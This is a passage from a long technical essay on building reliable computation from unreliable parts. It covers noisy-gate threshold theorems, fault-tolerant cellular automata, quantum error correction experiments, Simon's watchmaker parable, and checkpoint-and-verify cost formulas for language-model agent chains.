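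The impossibility results hold more widely, and they depend on whether noisy gates can store a bit. Computing a function of *n* inputs with *k*-input gates takes at least log *n*/log *k* layers, so the signal from some input has to survive that many noisy gates. Evans and Schulman showed that if majority gates can't preserve a bit through arbitrarily many layers, no other gates with the same number of inputs can do it in a formula. In that case, any function with enough inputs has at least one input that barely affects the formula's output.

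A different argument covers circuits in which one gate's output can feed several others. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a recent account. Each noisy gate passes on at most (1 − 2*e*)² of the information its correct output would have carried about an earlier signal. With *e* = 0.01, a chain of a hundred single gates passes on less than 2%. A circuit can compensate by sending a signal along several paths, but with *k*-input gates the number of paths can grow by at most a factor of *k* per layer. If *k*(1 − 2*e*)² is 1 or less, the extra paths can't make up for the loss. For a function that depends on *n* inputs, the output then carries at most 1/*n* of a bit about the right answer.

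| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | No circuit works at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Between the two columns, these results leave the question open for general circuits. Unger conjectured that his threshold holds for circuits as well.

The same argument shows that even error rates below the limit require a minimum amount of extra depth. For functions of very many inputs, a circuit of three-input gates must be at least 4% deeper than it could be without noise if the error rate is 1%, and at least fourteen times as deep if the rate is 20%.

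### When memory and control fail too

Von Neumann's model assumes that wires never fail, including the long ones needed for the scrambled connections of a large machine. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objected that this assumption protects the machine's whole error-correcting organisation, which lies in the wiring. He instead studied cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that each update their state at every tick based on the states of their neighbours. Any cell can err at any tick, and only the update rule is assumed to be free from error.

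Data stored in a machine built from unreliable gates decays even when unused, so the machine has to maintain it actively. Gács (2018) explains in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that running two computers and periodically comparing them does not help, because in a large machine both will almost certainly develop faults between comparisons. The machine has to correct errors everywhere at once, which requires it to work in parallel.

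Storage alone needs fairly little redundancy. Taylor's *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) used an error-correcting code to store *K* bits with a number of unreliable parts proportional to *K*. According to Gács, the data lasts for a time that grows as a power of the memory's size, and Kuznetsov later made this time exponential in the size. It can't grow faster than that, because in any finite memory enough parts will eventually fail at once to erase everything. A memory that must last for *T* steps therefore needs at least on the order of log *T* parts, even for a single bit.

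Toom's rule is a simple rule that can preserve a bit in two dimensions. Each cell takes the majority of its own state and those of its northern and eastern neighbours. At the north-eastern corner of an island of wrong cells, both of these neighbours are correct, so they outvote the corner cell and correct it. The island shrinks from that side until it disappears. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) proves that most other asymmetric local votes also work if all cells update together.

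A proved noise threshold is often just the highest error rate at which the proof works, and the actual threshold can be much higher. For example, Gács reports simulations in which Toom's rule kept its memory at error rates up to about 5%, at a time when the proof covered only rates up to one in ten million. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) raises the proved figure to one in 12,000, still hundreds of times lower than the rate tolerated in simulations.

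To compute with Toom's rule, a designer can stack two-dimensional sheets, store one symbol in each sheet, and run an ordinary one-dimensional computer across the stack. The design causes no delay, and the width of a sheet grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the computation's size. Gács called it the simplest design for reliable computation yet proposed. He also noted that nobody could build it to arbitrary size, because every cell generates heat and the inner cells cannot get rid of it.

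Local voting fails in one dimension because two neighbouring errors in a row of cells form an island that a three-cell vote can't remove, and after roughly 1/*e*² steps such islands have overwhelmed the memory. Gács's solution is a hierarchy in which blocks of cells simulate the cells of a second, more reliable automaton, blocks of which simulate a third, and so on. Each cell stores its position in its block and the current stage of the work. Errors can corrupt these records too, so the program must keep repairing its own organisation. The proof is very long, but the overhead in both space and time is still a power of the logarithm.

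A Turing machine is the classical model closest to a single agent that keeps notes. Its one processing unit moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) proved that such a machine can also run reliably for arbitrarily long, but the proof requires that the tape change only where the unit is working. If every cell decayed at a constant rate, a fixed share of the tape would go bad at each step while the unit could repair only a few cells.

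Their machine performs the main processing for each simulated step three times and changes the stored information only after a majority vote. The hardest part is protecting the control information. A burst of faults can leave the unit in a long stretch of plausible but meaningless data, with no sign of where it is or what it was doing. The unit therefore makes frequent short zigzags to compare the position and progress records of neighbouring cells, and repairs any mismatch before it moves on. The program is hard-wired, so faults can't alter it. A computation of *t* steps slows down by a factor of (log *t*)^(*α* log log *t*) for some constant *α*, which is more than any fixed power of log *t* but less than any power of *t*.

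*Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) analyses a receiver that decodes a noisy signal and then draws a conclusion from it, all on faulty hardware. If the second stage gets only the decoded result and the two stages share the hardware equally, the hardware's limit on how much information can reach the output is halved. This reduction disappears if the second stage also has access to the raw signal. The theory remains weak on control. When the receiver's control and bookkeeping are faulty as well, the paper proves only a conservative limit and gives no construction that reaches it.

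### What the theorems assume

The cellular-automaton and Turing-machine theorems allow some dependence between errors and let error rates vary from place to place. They require that, for any chosen set of *m* operations, the probability that all of them fail is at most *e*^*m*. This rules out common causes that can make any number of copies fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that all the copies of a signal are wrong at once. With three copies, the condition holds only if *e* is at least 0.01. With a hundred copies, *e* must be at least 0.87, which is far above any threshold.

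Gács opened his 1989 paper with a list of assumptions, and the constructions above rely on several more. Together they come to nine conditions.

1. The task is a known network of elementary operations, each with a definite right output for given inputs, and the network would give the right answer if every part worked.
2. Each signal has a small set of possible values, so that correct copies match exactly and a vote can pick them out.
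3. The error rate of every operation is below a fixed threshold, whatever its inputs and however large the task. A low average is not enough if some operations are much worse than others. Von Neumann himself called his single constant rate unrealistic, since it might change with a gate's inputs, its history and its surroundings.
4. Errors are independent, or at least satisfy the *e*^*m* condition.
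5. Faults are transient. A fault may leave any wrong value behind, but the part follows its rule again at the next step.
6. The copies that enter a vote have had separate histories, or scrambling has spread the wrong ones thinly enough that they rarely meet.
7. Correction runs throughout the computation and keeps pace with the errors, including those in stored data that nothing is currently using. A serial machine needs storage that does not decay between visits.
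8. The wiring or the program is free of errors. Control data, such as the current position and stage of the work, may be faulty only if the design repairs it too.
9. The input arrives correct and with enough redundancy to survive the first steps, and whatever reads the final output is as reliable as the answer needs to be.

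## What do quantum computers show about error thresholds?

Quantum computers need error correction on the scale of von Neumann's bundles, which ordinary computers never needed because transistors became so reliable. Newman and Satzinger (2024) report in *Making quantum error correction work* that even the best quantum devices typically fail at least once in every thousand operations, while most useful applications need billions or trillions of operations. Theorists proved in the 1990s that error correction could close this gap, and experimenters have recently begun to test the prediction on real hardware.

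### Why copying and voting fail

A quantum bit, or qubit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². It leaves the qubit in the state matching the result, which destroys α and β. A voter that measured three qubits would therefore erase the data it was meant to protect.

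No machine can copy an arbitrary qubit, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 onto a blank qubit, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the same machine turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two separate copies would instead have the state (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which also contains |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms unless α or β is zero. Quantum errors are also continuous, since α and β can drift by any small amount. Aharonov and Ben-Or recall in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* that some scientists concluded from these two facts that nobody could protect quantum data from noise.

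Applied twice, the failed copier produces α|000⟩ + β|111⟩, which spreads one qubit's data over three qubits without copying it. A computer can then measure the parity of two qubits, meaning whether they agree, without measuring the value of either. If noise flips the first qubit, the state becomes α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. In both terms the first two qubits disagree and the last two agree, so the two parity measurements have definite results that reveal nothing about α or β.

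| Error | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree |
| Qubit 1 flipped | disagree | agree |
| Qubit 2 flipped | disagree | disagree |
| Qubit 3 flipped | agree | disagree |

The pattern of results, called the syndrome, locates a single flipped qubit, and the computer flips it back. This works like a majority vote but uses only comparisons. In practice, extra "measure qubits" interact with the data qubits, and the machine reads only the measure qubits. Ordinary software called a decoder then works out which errors most probably caused the syndrome.

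Qubits can also suffer phase flips, which reverse the sign of β and have no counterpart in ordinary bits. A second kind of parity measurement detects them, and a full quantum code uses both kinds. Together, the two kinds also handle continuous errors. A qubit that has drifted slightly is in a combination of the correct state and a small flipped part, and the parity measurement leaves it with either no error or a complete flip that the code can correct.

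### The quantum threshold theorem

A code that protects stored data is not enough to protect a computation, because gates spread errors from one qubit to another and the circuits that measure parities also fail. Peter Shor showed how to compute despite these problems, but his method required the error rate of the parts to fall as the computation got longer. Aharonov and Ben-Or removed that requirement in work they first published in 1997. Alexei Kitaev independently did the same, as did Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek.

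Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill give a precise version of the threshold theorem in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*. If every operation, including leaving a qubit idle, fails independently with a probability below a fixed threshold, a noisy circuit can reproduce the results of any ideal circuit of *L* operations to any chosen accuracy. The number of operations and the running time each grow by a factor of at most a power of log *L* (polylogarithmic overhead).

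The theorem has requirements that von Neumann's gates met automatically. Like Gács's cellular automata, the machine must work in parallel, operating on many qubits at once. It also needs fresh qubits throughout the computation, because it can remove the disorder that noise creates only by moving it onto qubits and discarding them. The ordinary computing that interprets the measurements must also be reliable. If it is as noisy as the rest, the final answer can't be much more reliable than the last operation, as von Neumann found for a machine with a single output wire.

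### Concatenation

The original proofs use concatenation, which means nesting codes inside codes. The construction starts with a code that corrects one error per block of qubits. It replaces each gate of the ideal circuit with a gadget, a small circuit that performs the gate on encoded blocks and then corrects errors in them. In a well-designed gadget, a single fault leaves at most one error in each block, which the next correction removes. The encoded gate can therefore fail only if two faults occur close together.

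Let *p* be the error rate of a physical gate, and let *A* be the number of pairs of places in and just before a gadget where two faults could occur. The encoded gate then fails with probability at most *Ap*², which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below 1/*A*. Writing *p*_th for 1/*A* and treating the bound as an equality gives

*p*₁ = *p*²/*p*_th, or *p*₁/*p*_th = (*p*/*p*_th)².

The designer can now treat each gadget as if it were a gate and build larger gadgets out of these. The same argument applies again with *p*₁ in place of *p*, so every level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. After *j* levels,

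*p*ⱼ = *p*_th (*p*/*p*_th)^(2^*j*).

With a threshold of 1% and physical gates that fail 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the threshold, one level of coding gives an error rate of 10^−4, two levels give 10^−6 and three give 10^−10. If the gates fail 2% of the time, twice the threshold, the bound on the error rate rises to 4% after one level and 16% after two.

Each level multiplies the number of operations by a constant *c*, the size of the largest gadget, and doubles the exponent in the error formula. The exponent needed for a computation of *L* operations grows only as log *L*, so the total overhead of *j* levels, *c*^*j*, grows as a power of log *L*. That power is log₂ *c*, which can be large. If a gadget contains 100 operations, three levels replace every gate with a million operations.

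### Code distance and the surface code

Designers could also try to avoid nesting by using one code that corrects more errors. Aliferis and colleagues point out that for many families of codes, correcting more errors requires bigger gadgets, which work only at lower and lower error rates. The surface code avoids this problem because its qubits form a square grid, and each parity measurement involves at most four neighbouring data qubits, however large the grid.

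The size of such a code is its distance *d*, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the encoded data without changing any parity. A code of distance *d* can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, so a failure takes at least (*d* + 1)/2 of them. The error rate of the encoded qubit, or logical qubit, is therefore roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*_th)^((*d* + 1)/2).

Increasing the distance by two adds one to the exponent, which divides the logical error rate by about *p*_th/*p*. Experimenters call this ratio the suppression factor, Λ. Enlarging the code makes the logical qubit more reliable when *p* is below the threshold (Λ > 1) and less reliable when *p* is above it. A surface code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit. The distance needed grows as the logarithm of the computation's length, so the number of physical qubits grows as the square of that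 logarithm.

The quantum error threshold depends on the code, the circuit that measures the parities and the decoder, as Bravyi, Cross and colleagues (2023) explain in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*. Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated a threshold of about one in a million for their construction. Aliferis and colleagues proved that theirs works at error rates up to 2.73 × 10^−5, and they cite numerical work by Knill that suggests a threshold of about 3% for a different scheme. Codes with similar thresholds can differ greatly in overhead. The code of Bravyi, Cross and colleagues has a threshold of 0.8% in a standard noise model, about the same as the surface code, but it stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, where the surface code would need nearly 3,000 for the same protection.

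Each of these figures also assumes a particular kind of noise, and real noise never matches the assumption exactly. To establish that a machine is below threshold, an engineer therefore has to build codes of several sizes and check whether the larger ones fail less often, rather than just compare the error rates of the machine's parts with a published number.

### Google's below-threshold experiment

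Earlier attempts at quantum error correction typically made the error rate worse as researchers added qubits (American Physical Society, 2024). *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024), published online in *Nature* on 9 December 2024, reports that adding qubits lowered the error rate on a superconducting processor called Willow.

The largest code, a distance-7 surface code, used 101 of the processor's 105 qubits: 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits and 4 to remove leakage, an error in which a qubit ends up in a state that is neither 0 nor 1. To compare code sizes fairly, the team also ran four distance-5 codes and nine distance-3 codes on different parts of the same chip. They stored a known state, ran up to 250 cycles of parity measurement, then read the data qubits and checked whether the decoder recovered the original value.

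The achievement was that the logical error rate fell as the code grew, by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02 for each increase of two in distance. The distance-7 code had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle and kept its data for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. That is still very short. By the formula for von Neumann's one-bit loop, an error rate of 0.143% makes the stored value wrong about a quarter of the time after 250 cycles.

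The team also located the threshold directly by adding errors on purpose. They measured physical noise as the share of parity checks that detected an error, which was about 8% in normal operation. When they raised it to around 20%, the curves for the three code sizes crossed, and beyond that point the larger codes no longer had an advantage. Below the crossing, the logical error rate fell less steeply than the theory predicts, with about 80% of the ideal exponent. The team suspects correlated errors are the cause, and had evidence that such errors do more harm than their number suggests. On a second, 72-qubit processor, removing leakage from the data qubits reduced the share of checks that detected errors by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%.

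A useful machine must also interpret the syndromes as fast as it produces them. On the 72-qubit processor, a decoder kept pace with a distance-5 code for a million cycles, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. This run tested only the decoder's speed, because the code's error rate of 0.35% per cycle would have randomised the stored data long before the end. With real-time decoding, Λ was still about 2.0.

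With a suppression factor near 2, high reliability takes many physical qubits. Google projected that an error rate of one in a million would require a distance-27 code, with 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Far enough below the threshold, small improvements in the components greatly reduce the logical error rate. For example, halving the physical error rate would reduce that code's logical error rate by a factor of about 2^14, or 16,000.

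### The error floor

Google's team used a repetition code to study much lower error rates. This code corrects either bit flips or phase flips but not both. It needs far fewer qubits for a given distance, so they could reach distance 29 on the 72-qubit processor. They ran 20 billion cycles in 5.5 hours. Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 for each increase of two in distance. The improvement began to slow above distance 15, and the error rate levelled off at about 10^−10 per cycle. If the error rate had kept falling by a factor of 8.4 at each step, it would have dropped by another factor of about 200 million between distances 11 and 29.

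The main cause was a series of bursts in which around 30 neighbouring qubits became unreliable at once for about 400 microseconds. Six occurred during the experiment, or about one per hour. They were too rare to show up in measurements of average error rates, and none of the smaller codes was reliable enough to reveal them.

Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, later found a likely explanation for the floor. When ionising radiation strikes the chip, it breaks up some of the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor. The loose electrons shift the frequencies of nearby qubits for about a millisecond, which causes phase errors. The team ran a repetition code on one part of a chip while monitoring separate qubits beside it, and bursts of errors appeared in both at the same time. They call this a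 "plausible explanation", which is reasonable, since they did not observe the original six bursts.

Changes to the hardware and circuits made the bursts rarer and shorter, though adding qubits would not have removed the floor. Google's previous processor had a burst about every ten seconds, which produced a floor near 10^−6. Redesigning the junctions inside the qubits cut the rate to about one per hour. Kurilovich and colleagues then added control pulses that cancel slow frequency shifts, which shortened the bursts in their repetition code from about a millisecond to about ten microseconds. They warn that the same pulses may not work for other codes. The physicist John Preskill, in *Beyond NISQ* (2025), expects other types of quantum hardware to have mysterious and damaging rare events of their own.

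### Results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest result so far comes from the company Quantinuum, whose Helios processor uses trapped ions as qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested the colour code, a relative of the surface code, and fitted a suppression factor of 12. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, describes the failure rate of the largest code as a record low. In the table, Google's figures for distances 3 and 5 follow from its distance-7 result and its suppression factor.

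| Distance | Google, error per cycle | Quantinuum, error per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0.65% | 0.055% |
| 5 | about 0.31% | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 0.143% | 0.0005% |

The last Quantinuum figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. The step from distance 3 to 5 cut the error rate about 14-fold, while the step from 5 to 7 cut it only seven- or eightfold, but three failures are too few to tell whether the improvement is slowing. If a factor of 12 held for one more step, a distance-9 code with 121 qubits would have an error rate of about 4 in 10 million. Google's design would need more than ten times as many qubits to reach that rate. But Google's cycles take about a microsecond, compared with several milliseconds for Helios.

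Lavasani and colleagues also tested computation by running sequences of operations on two logical qubits. The error rate per operation was 9.5 × 10^−4 without encoding, 7 × 10^−4 at distance 3 and 7 × 10^−5 at distance 5. The operations were all Clifford gates, a restricted set that can't perform every quantum computation. A general-purpose machine needs at least one other type of gate, which usually requires specially prepared states and real-time decoding, whereas Quantinuum decoded its data afterwards.

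*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical error fell as the distance of the surface code grew on Nighthawk, a superconducting processor from IBM. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) cites a neutral-atom experiment in which going from distance 3 to distance 5 reduced errors by a factor of 2.14, the same as Google's. The match is a coincidence, because the atom experiment covered only four rounds and its decoder used information about which atoms were missing. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), a team carried out a full set of Clifford gates on a 107-qubit chip under repeated correction, without discarding the runs that went wrong.

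Threshold theorems also assume error rates stay low for the whole computation, but real devices drift. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025) describes a learning program that adjusts more than a thousand control settings on a Google processor, using only the errors the code detects. When the experimenters deliberately made the settings drift, the program made the logical error rate 2.4 times more stable.

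Several kinds of hardware can now store data at error rates below the threshold, and some can perform protected operations on it. But many applications need error rates below 10^−10, about 50,000 times lower than the best logical memory in these experiments. Quantinuum also hasn't tested for an error floor. Its distance-7 runs total 580,000 cycles, too few to reveal an event that happens once in three billion cycles.

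### Which correlations the theorems allow

Like their classical counterparts, the quantum theorems do not require faults to be perfectly independent. In the proof by Aliferis and colleagues, an adversary who remembers all earlier faults may make each new fault do anything, but the locations of the faults must satisfy the same *e*^*m* condition as in the cellular-automaton theorems. Aharonov and Ben-Or also allow correlations that fall off exponentially with distance in space and time. The 2005 theorem on long-range noise by Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill covers some correlations that fall off more slowly.

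All these theorems exclude an event that ruins a whole block with a fixed probability *q* per cycle, however large the block. With such an event, the logical error rate is roughly

*C* Λ^(−*d*/2) + *q*

for some constant *C*. The repetition-code data have this shape, with a steep fall in the first term until *q* dominates and forms the floor.

However, a shared cause does not always produce an error floor. In *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts*, Tan, Pattison and colleagues (2024) simulated bursts that raise the error rate of every qubit in a block for one cycle. For some combinations of burst strength and background noise, enlarging the block could still make the memory last arbitrarily long. During a mild burst, every qubit is less reliable, but the qubits still fail independently, so a large enough code can correct the errors. The damage therefore depends on how likely each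 part is to fail while the shared cause is present. That probability will also matter for language models whose errors share a cause, such as a confusing input.

### Kalai's objection

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts the threshold theorem as mathematics but doubts that physical devices can meet its conditions. He has conjectured that when qubits are highly entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be described one qubit at a time, their errors become correlated and tend to strike many of them together. Error-correcting codes rely on highly entangled states. In later work he has argued that small noisy devices have too little computational power to create good codes, and that engineers therefore won't be able to reduce the noise enough for error correction to help.

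If either argument is right, larger codes should fail to outperform smaller ones, but they have outperformed them at the sizes researchers have tried. Google's distance-7 code entangles 49 data qubits and fails less often than codes with 25 or 9. In Google's simulations of the 72-qubit processor, correlated errors accounted for an estimated 17% of the noise that limits Λ. On Helios, errors in one round were correlated only with errors in the same round and neighbouring rounds. Larger codes outperform smaller ones in both superconducting circuits and trapped ions, which also counts against Kalai because the two have very different sources of noise.

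Kurilovich and colleagues saw the same hourly bursts in monitoring qubits that were not part of any code, so entanglement was not the cause. The bursts therefore don't support Kalai's argument, even though they are the kind of collective failure he warned about. He could still be right about much larger machines, and no experiment with a hundred qubits can rule that out.

His objection concerns how errors behave when many qubits work together, so measurements of individual qubits could not have answered it, however good the qubits were. Only tests on a series of codes of increasing size could. Other redundant systems need the same test, in which the designer keeps the parts fixed, adds redundancy and checks whether the system's error rate keeps falling. The result holds only for the sizes tested. Google's repetition code, for example, looked as if it would improve indefinitely until it reached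 distance 15.

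## Can finished sub-parts protect long work from interruption?

A designer can run one copy of a computation, save each part as it is finished, and repeat only the work that gets lost, instead of running many copies side by side. The economist Herbert Simon made the best-known argument for this approach in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with a parable about two watchmakers.

### Hora and Tempus

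Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora designs his watches so that ten parts form a stable subassembly, ten of these form a larger one, and ten of the larger ones form the watch. Each watch therefore takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100, then 10, then 1), and a call undoes only the one he is working on.

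Suppose the phone rings with probability *p* while a watchmaker is adding any one piece. Let *W*ₙ be the average number of additions, including interrupted ones, that he needs to complete an assembly of *n* pieces. He first has to get *n* − 1 pieces together, which takes *W*ₙ₋₁ additions on average, and then try to add one more. With probability *p* the phone rings during that last addition and he starts again from nothing. So

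*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pW*ₙ, or *W*ₙ = (*W*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − *p*).

Starting from *W*₀ = 0, this builds up a geometric series whose sum is

*W*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p*.

With a 1% chance of interruption per piece, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs 10.57 additions per assembly, or about 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes 1,974 times as long. The gap depends heavily on how often interruptions occur.

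| Chance of interruption per piece | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

In the last row Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has to make 110 extra additions to join his subassemblies together.

Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. For each watchmaker, he multiplied the number of attempts per completed assembly by the work lost in an interrupted attempt, which he put at 100 pieces for Tempus and 5 for Hora. This works for Tempus, because almost all his attempts are interrupted. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each successful attempt takes ten additions. Simon's figures imply that Hora makes a watch in about 614 additions, when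 he would need 1,110 even without interruptions. Using Hora's true average of 9.6 additions per attempt roughly halves the ratio, but Simon's argument still holds.

Hora's advantage also grows with the size of the watch. For a watch of 10,000 parts, he would need one more level of sub-assemblies and do about ten times as much work, while Tempus would need about 4 × 10^45 additions. Hora's overhead per part stays practically constant, which is better than the logarithmic growth in the threshold theorems.

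Simon gets this result because the parable makes the problem much easier than von Neumann's. The watchmakers always notice an interruption immediately. A finished subassembly never comes apart, and the watch divides into pieces that a watchmaker can build separately and set aside. Neither watchmaker ever fits a part wrongly, so a phone call may destroy an unfinished subassembly but never leaves a defective one that looks finished.

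### Simon's claim about hierarchies

Many complex systems are hierarchies, in which parts are made of smaller parts, as organs are made of tissues and tissues of cells. Simon argued that this is because complex systems evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, so that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". He estimated that the time needed grows only with the number of levels, which is the logarithm of the number of elements. That holds if all the subassemblies on a level can form at the same time, as molecules can. Hora works alone, so his time grows in proportion to the number of parts. Simon said that nobody should take the parable's numbers seriously as an estimate for biology.

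He also described how such systems behave once they exist. In a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe later changes.

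The parable explains robust assembly, but not how evolution finds designs that work, which is a serious gap. Watson and Pollack point out in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that both watchmakers already know how a watch goes together, so neither has to search. Simon did give an example of search, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it blindly takes about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. However, the dials are independent, so hierarchy adds nothing. To show this, Watson and Pollack imagine a safe with 100 clicking dials in groups of ten, where each group makes a louder click when all its dials are right. The louder clicks don't reduce the number of tries.

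Another objection is that parts with few connections can still have a large effect on each other. For example, an engine has a simple interface with the rest of the car, but the car depends on it completely.

Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, reviews further doubts among philosophers of biology but considers the question open. Bill Wimsatt questioned whether an evolved organism still divides into the levels at which its parts first came together, and James Griesemer argued that the watchmaker story leaves out the dynamics of development. On the other side, Callebaut cites a simulation by Frenken and colleagues in which nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the others and displaced them. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, also based his argument on mutation and selection instead of assembly.

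For engineering, only the parable's account of assembly matters, and its arithmetic is sound. When an agent has to search for a solution, however, finishing a part helps only if some signal, like the click of the safe, shows that the part is right.

### How often to save

An agent's equivalent of a finished subassembly is a checkpoint, a saved state that the controller treats as correct. When the controller detects an error, it returns to the last checkpoint, which engineers call a rollback. But a model's wrong answer is harder to notice than an interruption like a phone call, so a verifier has to check the work before the controller saves it, and checking uses extra resources.

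Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the cost for a chain of *n* steps that the controller checks after every *k* steps. Each step fails independently with probability *e*, a check costs as much as *c* model calls, and the verifier never errs. If a segment of *k* steps contains an error, the agent repeats the whole segment. One attempt costs *k* + *c* and succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so a segment takes (1 − *e*)^−*k* attempts on average. With *n*/*k* segments, the expected cost of the chain is

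*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)^−*k*.

This agent is worse off than the watchmakers because it discovers an error only at the end of a segment, so it wastes the steps it takes after the error. If Tempus noticed interruptions only when he reached the thousandth part, he would need 23 million additions per watch instead of 2.3 million.

Frequent checks are expensive, and infrequent ones make each error more expensive. To find the best interval, write *β* for −ln(1 − *e*), which is close to *e* when errors are rare. The logarithm of *T*(*k*)/*n* is then ln(1 + *c*/*k*) + *βk*. Its derivative is zero when *k*² + *ck* = *c*/*β*, which gives

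*k** = ½[√(*c*² + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*].

When *ce* is small, this is approximately √(*c*/*e*). Under this square-root rule, checks should be twice as far apart if each check takes four times as much work or if errors become four times as rare.

Engineers have long used a similar rule, the Young–Daly formula, to decide how often a large computation should save its state. The formula gives an interval √2 times as long because it assumes that the machine detects a crash immediately and so loses only half a segment on average.

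With an error rate of one in a thousand and a check that uses as much compute as one model call, the best interval between checks is 31 steps. The chain then uses about 6.5% more compute than it would with no errors and no checks. A million-step chain would use the compute of about 1,065,000 calls and would always end correctly. By the product rule, an unprotected chain of that length has practically no chance of ending correctly.

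If the controller checks every step with a perfect verifier, the expected work per step is (1 + *c*)/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate and *c* is the work of a check relative to one attempt at the step. This is finite for any error rate below 100%, so there is no lower threshold that the error rate must stay under. Moore and Shannon could use arbitrarily bad relays because they assumed that wires never failed, and the perfect verifier has the same effect here. The guarantee no longer holds if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong work.

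The square-root rule also assumes that each check takes a fixed amount of work. If a reviewer has to read every step, so that the work per check is proportional to *k*, Zhao and colleagues show that checking after every step is best. Longer segments then don't reduce the total work of checking, but they still increase the work lost to each error.

### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Each task was a chain of 16 arithmetic steps. At every step the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. They first measured an error rate of 0.049 per step on separate chains. At that rate, 44.8% of unprotected chains should be correct. Of 100 new chains, 51 were correct.

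They then set the price of a check at 1, 4 or 16 model calls and predicted which interval would be cheapest. Putting *e* = 0.049 into the formula gives these expected costs per chain, in model calls:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 | Check costs 4 | Check costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | **24** | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | **36** | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | **71** |

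The cheapest intervals in the experiment were 4, 8 and 16, as predicted. The match at the highest price is weak evidence, because the predicted costs of intervals 8 and 16 differ by less than half a percent. The number of attempts per segment is more informative. The forecast was 1.22 for four-step segments and 2.23 for sixteen-step segments, and the measured averages were 1.21 and 2.08.

A second experiment compared rollback with other policies, including repeated sampling and checking each step individually. Each check counted as 0.874 model calls, the measured usage when the model itself gave a yes-or-no verdict. A rule fixed in advance selected rollback every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest model calls of those that kept failures below 10%. One chain failed, and the average was 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast.

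However, the verifier was a program that combined each segment's multiplications and additions into a single formula and computed the right answer itself, so it could have done the whole task without a model. The experiments support the cost formula but don't show where an agent would get such a verifier for work that programs can't already do.

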